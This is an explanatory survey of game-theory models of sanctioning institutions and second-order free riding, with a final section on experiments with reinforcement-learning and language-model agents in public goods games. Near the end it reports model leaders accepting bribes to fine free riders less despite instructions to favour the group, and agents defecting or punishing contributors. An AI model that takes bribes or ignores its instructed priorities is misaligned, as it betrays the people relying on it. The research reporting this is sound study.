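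Withholding a contribution saves 1. A lone defector loses by it if I is above 0.2, so universal contribution is then stable. But a player surrounded by defectors gains by contributing only if I is above 1. Between these values, a compulsory game has two stable outcomes, and the population reaches full cooperation only if enough players contribute at the start. Under Sasaki and colleagues' equations, the required shares are:

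| Total fine per participant (I) | Contributors needed if participation is compulsory | Contributors needed if players can stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |
| 0.25 | 89% | None |
| 0.5 | 52% | None |
| 0.7 | 30% | None |
| Above 1 | Almost none | None |

If players can stay out, they abandon a game full of defectors, and contributors can start again in small groups. Occasional random changes are then enough to bring the population to full cooperation from any starting point, as long as I is above 0.2. A compulsory game can also escape universal defection, but in general the smallest fine that achieves this is n times as large.

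The option to leave helps cooperation much less when the authority uses rewards instead of punishments. Contributors share the total reward, so in a compulsory game some players contribute once it exceeds 0.2 per participant. All players contribute only when it exceeds 1, whether or not they can leave. By the formulas in Sasaki (2013), *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, rewards between 0.2 and about 0.28 per participant support some cooperation in a compulsory game but none in an optional game with an entrance fee of 0.5.

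People did not follow this pattern in an experiment by Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*. Punishment raised cooperation more than rewards did when participation was compulsory, but rewards had the stronger effect when people could leave. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that combining rewards with the option to leave makes people expect better behaviour from one another, an effect the model leaves out.

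Sasaki and colleagues also avoid second-order free riding, the problem that the fund was meant to solve, because everyone who joins their game pays an entrance fee. They assume that the authority alone controls the fines and can exclude anyone who doesn't pay, and they leave open how such an authority could arise.

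## What keeps a sanctioning institution from being starved or abused?

An institution that punishes free riders needs people to fund it and people to run it. People can save money by letting others fund it, and enforcers can earn extra by taking bribes. The institution therefore depends on the same kind of cooperation it is supposed to produce. A well-established punishment fund can protect its income by fining everyone who doesn't pay, but only if the people who collect the fines are honest.

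### Solving a hard problem through an easier one

In *The social leverage effect*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024) propose that people may support institutions out of concern for their reputation. That concern cannot prevent cheating that brings large gains or that hardly anyone sees. But supporting an institution may require little sacrifice and be easy to observe, so concern for reputation may be enough to motivate it. If the institution then makes cheating less profitable or more visible, reputation indirectly sustains cooperation that it could not sustain alone.

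The shared forests of rural Japan are a historical example. Nobody could watch every household in a large forest, so villages hired monitors, called detectives, to catch and fine people who took too much. It was much easier to see whether a few detectives were doing their job.

The model has long-lived "actors" and "choosers" who each appear for only one round. In every round, an actor faces one of two situations:

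1. With probability q, he meets a chooser, who can trust him at a cost of k. Being trusted is worth v to the actor. He can then reciprocate, which costs him c<sub>1</sub> and gives the chooser b, or cheat.
2. Otherwise, he decides whether to pay c<sub>2</sub> to the institution, which gives him nothing in return.

The institution multiplies the payments by an efficiency factor. It can use the result to reward actors who reciprocate, to fine those who cheat, or to make cheating easier to see. The next chooser sees an actor's last action with probability p<sub>1</sub> if the actor was trusted and p<sub>2</sub> if he had to decide whether to pay. Choosers trust actors they have seen reciprocate or pay, and distrust those they have seen cheat or withhold payment.

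Actors differ in their patience, δ, which is the value they place now on one unit in the next round. If choosers never trust an actor whose last action they missed, he reciprocates without an institution when

δ × p<sub>1</sub> × q × v ≥ c<sub>1</sub>.

The left side is what he can expect to gain from being seen to reciprocate. Now suppose that an institution fines cheats an amount f and raises the chance of being seen by m. He then reciprocates when

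δ × (p<sub>1</sub> + m) × q × (v − f) ≥ c<sub>1</sub> − f,

and he pays the institution when

δ × p<sub>2</sub> × q × (v − f) ≥ c<sub>2</sub>.

In a case with q = 0.5, v = 2, p<sub>1</sub> = 0.25 and p<sub>2</sub> = 0.75, as in the paper's numerical examples, reciprocating costs 0.5 and paying the institution costs a third of that. The institution triples what it receives, so if 90 percent of actors pay, it has 0.45 units to spend on each meeting with a chooser. It spends half on fines and half on monitoring.

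| | No institution | With the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for cheating | 0 | 0.225 |
| Chance that the next chooser sees what a trusted actor did | 25% | 70% |
| Patience needed to reciprocate | 2 | 0.44 |
| Patience needed to pay | – | 0.25 |

Patience cannot exceed 1, so without the institution nobody reciprocates. With it, anyone with a patience of at least 0.44 does.

Trusting actors who pay must also be worthwhile for choosers. If trusting costs 0.5 and a chooser gets back 1 when the actor reciprocates, at least half of payers must reciprocate. This holds if, for example, half of all actors have a patience above 0.44, because 56 percent of payers then reciprocate.

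### When leverage fails

The institution has to be efficient. If it turned each unit it received into only a third of a unit of incentives, the patience needed to reciprocate would be 1.6, more than anyone has, so everyone would still cheat. Enough actors also have to contribute. In the example, if fewer than about 36 percent did, even the most patient would cheat. A population of impatient people therefore cannot support the institution, however well designed it is.

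The payment must also help choosers judge whom to trust. If it is so small that most cheats make it too, choosers have no reason to trust people who pay, and the payers then have no reason to keep paying. Where people would cooperate anyway, the institution wastes money, although this loss is at most 1 percent in the paper's examples.

Lie-Panis and colleagues point to evidence that institutions work best where people are already cooperative. Across 23 societies, people were more honest where institutions were better, even when they could cheat without being caught. In 1970, Italy gave its new regional governments the same powers, yet the political scientist Robert Putnam found that some performed far better than others. The best predictor of performance was how much people took part in groups such as sports clubs and choral societies. These correlations fit the model, but good institutions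 may also make people more honest.

### Does this end the regress?

Choosers protect themselves when they distrust someone who doesn't pay for the sanctioning institution, since that person would probably cheat them. Nobody has to reward or punish choosers to make them do this, so the model needs no third order of enforcement.

But the model has no enforcers. The institution automatically converts payments into fines and monitoring at a fixed rate, and Lie-Panis and colleagues leave the possibility that people subvert it for personal gain to later research. They also analyse only equilibria, so they do not show how a population would come to support an institution that doesn't exist yet.

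The model also assumes that choosers never misjudge what they see. Where people disagree about reputations, a public body could judge for everyone. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* finds that reliance on such a body can spread by imitation, depending on the body's size and how far it tolerates antisocial behaviour. The people who run this body would also need to be honest.

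### Enforcers who take bribes

Lie-Panis (2026) extends the argument to enforcers in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*. The Japanese detectives had an obvious opportunity to abuse their power to demand cash and sake from offenders, but there were few of them and the villagers could see what they did. Elinor Ostrom observed that in long-lasting commons, monitors who catch offenders gain prestige, and communities can easily dismiss those who neglect their work. Modern societies add more layers. In aviation, supervisors check mechanics, airlines' safety departments check supervisors, national authorities check airlines, and elected officials answer for the authorities. Each layer has fewer people to watch than the one below.

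The condition for reciprocating suggests that a monitor will stay honest when he expects to lose more in the future by taking a bribe than the bribe is worth. Suppose his post is worth 10 to him in future pay and standing, taking a bribe gives him a 50 percent chance of losing it, and he values the future at 80 percent of the present. His expected loss from taking a bribe is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. An offender who faces a fine of 3 will offer at most 3, so the monitor refuses. If the fine rises to 6, the offender can offer 5 and both gain. Larger fines therefore deter free riders only if oversight of the monitors also improves.

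The chain of oversight also has to end somewhere. In Lie-Panis's example, it ends with citizens who hold officials to account. But each of the millions of citizens has little influence and little reason to spend time checking on officials. Holding officials to account is again a public good on which people can free ride, though visible scandals make this a smaller problem than watching every mechanic.

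People in power may not need to break the rules if they can write them. Powers, in *The institutional approach for modeling the evolution of human societies*, follows the economist Leonid Hurwicz in treating an institution as a political game whose outcome sets the rules of everyday economic life. An earlier game may have set the rules of the political one, and so on, but Powers argues that this chain ends at facts nobody can change, such as the laws of physics and the total resources available. These limits do not guarantee a fair outcome. In hunter-gatherer groups, everyone typically has a say in the rules. After the rise of agriculture, leaders with more resources could shape the rules so that most of the surplus went to them.

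### When free riders punish contributors

Peer punishment is open to a different abuse. Most of the earlier models allow contributors to fine defectors but not the other way round. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, removed this restriction. Players in groups of five can contribute, defect or stay out for a fixed income, and each can then pay to punish contributors, defectors, abstainers or any combination of them. This gives 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak calculated how common each would be in the long run for 100,000 random choices of the payoffs:

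| | No punishment | Only contributors punish, and only defectors | Anyone may punish anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Defectors | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Abstainers | 48% | 8% | 37% |

Once everybody can punish, punishment no longer increases cooperation. The option to abstain had helped cooperation because contributors could return once most people abstained, but abstainers who punish contributors prevent this. In one of Rand and Nowak's examples, abstaining earns 1, and a punisher gives up 0.3 to reduce his target's payoff by 1. A lone contributor in a group with four such abstainers has nobody to play with, so he also earns 1, but he then loses 4 when they punish him. The abstainers lose only about 0.01 each on average, because few of them meet him. Defectors can keep abstainers out in the same way, so punishment protects whatever most people are already doing.

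Cooperation stayed below 50 percent for more than 98 percent of the payoffs tested. The exceptions tended to combine very productive contributions with very weak punishment.

People sometimes punish contributors. Rand and Nowak reanalysed public goods experiments from 16 cities. In 11 of them, including Boston, Seoul and Istanbul, participants were significantly more likely to punish people who gave less than they did, compared with people who gave at least as much. In the other five, including Muscat, Minsk and Riyadh, there was no significant difference.

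It is less clear that abstainers are responsible for antisocial punishment. In an online experiment with 196 people, those who had chosen to stay out of an optional game spent more on punishing full contributors in a later compulsory game, as the model predicts. But in later field experiments with more diverse participants, low contributors did most of the antisocial punishing, and abstainers punished contributors very little.

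Cooperation can survive if only participants may punish each other, but someone would have to enforce that rule. Giving punishment to a central fund doesn't prevent abuse either, because defectors can pool their money to punish cooperators. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* models groups with two rival funds, each of which punishes the other side and anyone on its own side who doesn't pay.

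### Punishers with a reputation to protect

In Rand and Nowak's model, players cannot find out in advance who punishes whom. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, antisocial punishment*, argue that antisocial punishment succeeds because of this anonymity. In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, a donor decides whether to help a recipient, who can then punish the donor. Recipients may punish those who refuse to help, those who help, everybody or nobody. With probability λ, the donor knows beforehand how the recipient will react.

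Suppose most donors are opportunists, who help if they know that the recipient punishes refusals and otherwise refuse. Help is worth 4 to the recipient and punishing costs him 1. A recipient who punishes refusals gets help whenever the donor knows about him, so he gains 4λ on average. The rest of the time he gets no help and pays to punish, which costs him 1 − λ. Punishing therefore pays if

4λ > 1 − λ,

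or when λ is above 0.2. In a population of 80, the exact threshold is 0.19. Just below it, the population ends up with nobody helping, if players always copy whoever earns more. Just above it, the population is cooperative about 90 percent of the time.

Above the threshold, punishing those who help is a mistake, because opportunists refuse to help anyone known for punishing helpers. Punishing those who refuse to help leaves the punisher better off, so second-order free riders have no advantage over him. The result holds even if the punisher loses as much as the target, as he might when targets retaliate.

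Cooperation can still break down through drift. Opportunistic donors may give way to donors who always help, and recipients willing to punish may then give way to recipients who never do, since there is nobody left to punish. After these two steps, defectors can spread.

Hilbe and Traulsen show that reputation can make punishment responsible, but they do not fully answer Rand and Nowak. Their model has no abstainers, who do most of the damage to cooperation in Rand and Nowak's. The required level of information also rises with group size, so this solution is weakest in large groups. Hilbe and Traulsen suggest that this may be why most large societies rely on central institutions instead.

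### Enforcement that adjusts to behaviour

An institution could save money and limit abuse by punishing less when most people cooperate. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Ke, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models enforcement that rises with defection and relaxes with cooperation. Players meet in pairs. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A defector who meets a cooperator would earn T, but the institution takes a share E of this, where E is the current level of enforcement. The cooperator would earn S without enforcement, and enforcement changes this by a × E × T. The accuracy of punishment, a, is 1 if the cooperator receives everything the institution takes, 0 if the cooperator receives nothing, and negative if the punishment hurts the cooperator too.

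If x is the share of cooperators, their advantage over defectors is

x[1 − (1 − E)T] + (1 − x)(S + aET).

Cooperation and enforcement then change at these rates:

change in x = x(1 − x) × cooperators' advantage

change in E = E(1 − E) × [(1 − x) − wx]

The weight w sets how strongly cooperators relax enforcement. With w = 1, enforcement rises when most players defect and falls when most cooperate. The outcome depends on the payoffs and the accuracy:

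| T | S | Accuracy a | Outcome with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | Everyone defects under maximum enforcement |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Cooperation and enforcement rise and fall in cycles |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.8 | Half cooperate, with enforcement at 44% |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.2 | Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the start |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | Everyone defects under maximum enforcement |

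In the first row, even maximum enforcement fails because it only takes away what defectors gain from cooperators. When nearly everyone defects, defectors have no such gains to lose, while a cooperator still earns −0.6 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.2. The last row shows the damage that misdirected punishment can do, since 37.5 percent of players would cooperate at these payoffs without enforcement.

Full cooperation can last only if T is below 1, so that defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating even without punishment. If T is above 1, enforcement fades as cooperation spreads, and defecting then earns more again. When cooperation and enforcement both settle at steady levels, 1/(1 + w) of the players cooperate. The share can be higher if S is positive and T is low enough for enforcement to die out. Where enforcement is still needed, an institution that relaxes more slowly sustains more cooperation.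 In the third row, reducing w from 1 to 0.25 would raise cooperation from 50 to 80 percent, while enforcement would rise only from 44 to 48 percent.

Ke and colleagues do not include the cost of enforcement, so their model cannot show whether the savings from relaxing enforcement would make up for the lost cooperation. In the model, enforcement can also rise again when needed without anyone having to agree to pay for it.

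### Who decides whether to have an institution?

People can also adopt an institution by voting for it. *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* (2022) models individuals who vote as a group or by moving to a group with the rules they prefer. They learn from their own experience and from watching others, with limited memory and information. Costly punishment can win such votes, but it is in serious danger if the people who decide together are not the ones who share the public good. Existing experiments largely confirmed the model's main results.

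The eight-player game shows why. Suppose an institution costs each member 0.2 and makes all its members contribute. If the eight players vote together, each earns 0.8 with the institution and 0 without it, so they should all vote for it. Now suppose they live in two villages of four, which share the same public good but vote separately:

| | The other village adopts | The other village does not |
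|---|---|---|
| Own village adopts | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Own village does not | 1 | 0 |

Each villager earns 0.2 more if his own village votes against the institution, whatever the other village does. Free riding therefore shifts from individuals to villages, and both villages reject the institution and earn 0, even if everyone understands the game and votes honestly.

An institution can also start without a vote. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) begins with a fund that rewards people for cooperating. If the fund also rewards those who pay for punishment, it can move a large population from free riding to supporting a punishment fund, after which the reward fund disappears.

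An institution needs to attract members and get them to keep their promises. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models firms that can commit to coordinating their choice of technology, and an institution with a limited budget that can reward them for joining or for complying. In one version of the model, coordination nearly disappeared when most of the budget went to rewards for joining.

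### How institutions spread between groups

Groups may also copy institutions that seem to work elsewhere. *Source-sink cooperation dynamics constrain institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (Hébert-Dufresne, Waring and colleagues, 2021) found that this copying can go wrong when cooperative behaviour also spreads between groups. In the simulations, each group has 20 members and an institution with a strength from 0 to 5. Cooperation spreads faster within groups that have stronger institutions, and individuals sometimes stop cooperating. Each cooperator brings the group a benefit of 0.18, while each level of institutional strength has a fixed cost. Groups tend to adopt the level that appears most successful.

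Institutions and cooperation flourished together when the cost per level was low enough, but in one set of simulations both collapsed everywhere once it rose above about 1.9. At that cost, an institution of strength 1 is worth having only if it produces at least 11 more cooperators than a group without one would have. If groups without institutions already have five cooperators, the institution must bring the number to 16. Anything that makes groups without institutions look better therefore makes institutions harder to justify.

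Contact between groups can weaken sanctioning institutions. In a model where behaviour and institutions spread faster between groups, groups without institutions had more cooperators and looked more successful, so others weakened their own institutions and total cooperation fell. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues call this institutional free riding. They suggest that American states with weak Covid-19 rules may have benefited from habits that spread from stricter states, which would have made the weak rules look better than they were.

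The equations suggest a slightly different explanation for groups with no institution. These groups cannot pick up cooperation from outside, because it spreads at a rate proportional to the strength of the group's own institution. Their cooperators are left over from before the group abandoned its institution. Similarly, a town that repeals its food safety rules may look no worse for a while because its businesses keep their old habits, and other towns may copy the repeal before those habits fade.

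Either way, groups judge an institution by results it did not produce. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues therefore expect campaigns to be partly self-defeating if they spread cooperative behaviour without the institution behind it. They recommend pilot projects that are likely to succeed, so that other groups can copy the behaviour and the institution together.

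## What happened when AI agents were given these mechanisms?

Researchers have tried these mechanisms on two kinds of AI agent. Reinforcement learners start by acting at random and learn to repeat the actions that earn them more. Language-model agents read a description of the game and reply with a move, so they can draw on what they learned about such games in training. The games are artificial, but according to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), a model's behaviour in them predicts how well teams of such models do scientific work.

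### Group size matters for AI agents too

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested what happens without any further mechanism. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three repeated games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited, and had the models turn these into code. In a simulated population, 512 users each ran one of the strategies. Users tended to copy the model and instruction of others who earned more, following the imitation formula described earlier. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0 percent) to the best (100 percent), the populations ended up here:

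| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game with r = 2 | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

The agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not retaliate against a particular free rider. But with the multiplier r fixed at 2, each contribution also returns less to the contributor in larger groups. The drop in cooperation in the public goods game therefore reflects both weaker retaliation and a weaker incentive to contribute, as in many of the mathematical models.

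Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four possible remedies in small games. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the older GPT-4o from May 2024. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, and they all played in every combination. The remedies were:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent and see the last three rounds.
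- Reputation: players change partners every round but see what their new partners did recently.
- Mediation: a neutral program moves on behalf of any player that delegates to it, following a rule that everybody knows.
- Contracts: players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the rules themselves and then voted on them. In the three-player public goods game, each player earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. The last column is for a population in which higher-earning models had become more common.

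| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Public goods game after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' actions only | 41% | 17% | – |
| Reputation, with the actions of partners' past partners | 36% | 10% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 100% |

Repetition was much less effective with three players than with two. The two games also have different payoffs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size, but the difference is in the direction theory predicts.

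### Reputation and the choice of partners

Reputation was the weakest of the four remedies, although it should allow agents to discipline free riders they will never meet again. Part of the trouble came in the first round of the public goods game, when no one had a record yet and all the models except the two versions of Gemini withheld their contributions at least half of the time. From then on, agents nearly always defected against partners who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers, so they did not reward a good record.

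Giving agents information about their partners' past partners made outcomes slightly worse. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, Shunners need this kind of information to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that language models handle long histories badly.

Language models may be better at judging others than at acting on a reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Pires, Samson and colleagues asked models to judge people who had helped or refused to help somebody, then simulated a population that used the models' standards. Newer models in most families had moved from image scoring, which condemns every refusal, towards a standing rule that excuses refusals to help the undeserving. The newer standards supported more cooperation when everybody shared the same opinions. But the models' judgments varied with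 the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, and even more with the setting of the story, so two agents could easily disagree about the same act.

Rand and colleagues had students play a separate game in pairs alongside a group project, but few experiments have done this with AI agents. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) came close by giving agents reputations and letting them cut their links to defectors. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) report that this combination raised cooperation in a public goods game from 19 to 85 percent. The agents received both tools together, so the result does not show the effect of cutting links alone.

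Ng and Shen tested link-cutting in a market. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could accept a trade and then fail to deliver. Over 200 rounds, programs that always cheated joined the market in three waves, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. Honest agents earned 1,352 units each when they could cut links and choose new partners, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk. The advantage grew from 7 percent before the cheating programs joined to 19 percent in the last 50 rounds. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so chance could account for some of the difference. The market also consisted of two-party trades, so there was no common pool to free ride on.

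### Learning to form an alliance

Models of ZD alliances assume that the allies have already agreed to act together. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, asked whether reinforcement learners would find allies for themselves. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always somebody else's loss, but two players can still gain together at the expense of a third.

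Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions, and fixed the behaviour of one player. In 54 percent of the games, at least one fixed behaviour left the other two players in a social dilemma, where each may be tempted to let the other down.

They then trained agents on a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each and take turns. On each turn, a player must give one of its own chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. If everyone throws their chips away, each player gets a third of the prize. Two players who exchange chips get half each and leave the other player with nothing, but the one who gives first may get no chip in return.

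Three agents that each learned only from their own rewards soon threw all their chips away. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one of them with a program that copied the first agent's behaviour, the first agent learned to give it chips. So the learner could cooperate with a partner that already reciprocated, but three learners could not establish reciprocity on their own. A lone cooperator in a population of defectors faces much the same difficulty.

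Agents began forming alliances once they could make contracts. On each turn, every agent could propose a contract by naming a partner, an action for that partner and an action for itself. If two agents' offers matched, the game forced both to comply. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, they consistently shared the prize and shut out the third. When all three could, they competed for deals and formed no lasting alliance.

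Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that agents could break. An agent that signed lost 1 point if it didn't keep its promise within six turns. Early in training, agents acted at random and broke most of their promises, so they would have learned never to sign. To prevent this, the researchers made them offer contracts at random some of the time. The agents eventually learned to form two-player alliances, though they gave fewer chips than under binding contracts.

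These alliances only move a fixed prize from one player to the others. The experiment shows how learners can come to trust an ally, but not whether an alliance would get outsiders to contribute to a common good. It also relies on outside enforcement, since the game's rules either forced agents to keep their promises or fined them for breaking them.

### Contracts and mediators in a public goods game

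Later work applied contracts to dilemmas in which everybody can gain. According to Tewolde and colleagues, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), shows that some kinds of contract rule out every inefficient equilibrium, although they may divide the gains unequally.

A simple contract is enough to sustain cooperation in the three-player game. A player gains 0.5 by withholding a contribution, but if each free rider has to pay 0.3 to each of the other two players, he loses 0.6, so contributing is better whatever the others do. Of the contracts that the language models proposed for this game, 94 percent made contributing at least as good as withholding in every case.

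A mediator works more like an alliance. Suppose the mediator program contributes for everyone if all three players delegate to it, and otherwise withholds for those who did. A player that stays out then earns 1 instead of 1.5. Self-interested allies would struggle to make a threat to contribute only if everybody joins believable, but the mediator's threat is believable because the program cannot change its rule.

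The drawback of mediation is that one player who doesn't delegate is enough to end cooperation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, which helps explain why mediation achieved only 47 percent of the possible gain with three players but 83 percent with two.

Mediation also did best in Ng and Shen's market, where honest agents earned 1,556 units with it. Contracts did slightly worse than talk alone, at 1,130 units. Agents let 725 of their 4,817 contracts expire, rejected 723 more, and broke about a fifth of those that came due. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 without. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, players voted once on a contract for a single decision. The two results suggest contracts help when agreeing to them is easy, though the experiments also used different models and games.

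In both experiments, the software carried out the contracts and the mediators' rules at no charge to the agents, so no agent could free ride by letting others fund enforcement.

### Paying to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation themselves. It adapted an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people could choose to join a group with sanctions. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined a group with or without sanctions and decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within each group. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend 1 token to add 1 token to another member's total or deduct 3 from it. Full cooperation would have earned each agent 52 tokens a round, compared with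 40 if everyone free rode.

Between January and March 2025, the researchers tested four conventional models and several "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
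| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four are the conventional models. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning come from one run each, and the others from five.

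Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute the free riding to the kind of reasoning these models use. They used GPT-4o to sort the agents' explanations into categories. Agents whose cooperation increased over time were 63 percentage points more likely to appeal to cooperation than those that increasingly defected, while the defectors more often cited equilibrium play or the advantages of free riding. One explanation from o1-mini was that nothing enforced cooperation in the sanction-free group, so contributing nothing would earn the most. That is correct for a single round, but leaves out the option of joining the other group.

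More reasoning probably does not cause free riding by itself. When o3-mini reasoned more, average contributions rose, although payoffs fell. In *CoopEval*, recent models defected whether or not they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o never free rode in the sanctions experiment, but it free rode about 80 percent of the time in *CoopEval*'s one-shot public goods game. One likely reason is that *CoopEval* told the models to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal.

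The cooperative models also enforced cooperation very differently from people. Gürerk's participants punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. DeepSeek-V3 punished once for every 20 rewards, and GPT-4o never punished. A reward gave the recipient only as much as the giver gave up, so the agents gained nothing by exchanging rewards. No group played without the option of sanctions, so the experiment cannot show that sanctions caused the high contributions. Llama-3.3-70B might have contributed just as much without them.

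### When punishment lowers contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared groups of agents with and without the option to punish each other. Groups of four played ten rounds, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In the punishment condition, agents could also spend a token after each round to anonymously take 3 from another member. All the agents ran versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Punishment lowered the agents' last-round contributions at every model size, whereas in comparable experiments with people it raises them from about 3 tokens to 15.

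| Parameters | Last contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment for each extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

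Teo attributes the drop to the economic cost of the sanctions. The agents also often punished the wrong members, although Teo presents this only as a secondary observation that needs replication. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more. Revenge does not explain this, since agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors, and even with that model, contributions did not rise.

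Teo also argues that the models do not adjust during a game. They seem to classify the type of game and cooperate at a fixed level for that type. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose, so punishment had less room to raise them. People who end at 3 tokens can gain 12, but the 7-billion-parameter model was already at 15.6 and could gain at most 4.4.

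The evidence for the drop is not very strong. Teo repeated the punishment condition with different names for the same action, found no consistent effect of harsher words, and concluded that the cost must be responsible. But changing the name affected contributions as much as the punishment did. With 14 billion parameters, the last contribution ranged from 5.9 tokens when the prompt used the word "points" to 10.7 when it used "punishment". With 7 billion, calling the sanction a "fee" produced 16.0 tokens, slightly more than having no sanction. Teo did not vary the cost, so the experiment does not directly test whether it caused the drop. The software also counted any answer it could not read as a decision not to punish.

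These results are consistent with those of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose experiment differed in design. Their agents chose whether to live under sanctions and could give rewards, while Teo's agents had no choice about the punishment system and could only do harm. Teo also measured what punishment added, rather than how much agents contributed when sanctions were available. The most cooperative models in the earlier experiment hardly punished anyone, so both experiments are compatible with the view that these models did not use punishment to discipline free riders, whether or not they cooperated for other reasons.

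Punishment did badly in Ng and Shen's market too. When honest agents could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone else, they earned 685 units, the lowest of all eight conditions. Ng and Shen blame second-order free riding, meaning that agents left the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished, the agents should have earned about as much as with talk alone, and they were already earning 41 percent less in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived. Perhaps they wasted resources on punishing each other, which would be a different failure from second-order free riding.

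### Leaders who can take bribes

A group can avoid second-order free riding by giving one member the power to fine the rest at no cost to itself. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the newest models in any of these experiments. In 4,320 games of 15 rounds, five agents received 10 points a round to contribute, keep or send to one another. One agent was the leader throughout and could both fine the others and accept payments from them.

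GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders less if they offered bribes, even when the leaders were told to put the group's earnings first. Members of the Claude Haiku 5.5 groups seldom offered bribes, but their leaders misjudged how much to punish and wasted some of the gains from cooperation.

It is easy to fine too much in this game because fines destroy points. At the lowest return that Baltaji and Varshney used, the game multiplied contributions by 1.5, so each point contributed added only 0.5 to the group's total. A 5-point fine was then worthwhile only if it raised contributions by at least 10 points. At the highest return, an increase of 2 points was enough.

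The researchers also tried publishing everyone's past contributions, the offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. This had mixed effects on contributions. When one member always free rode and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publishing the record significantly reduced the group's earnings.

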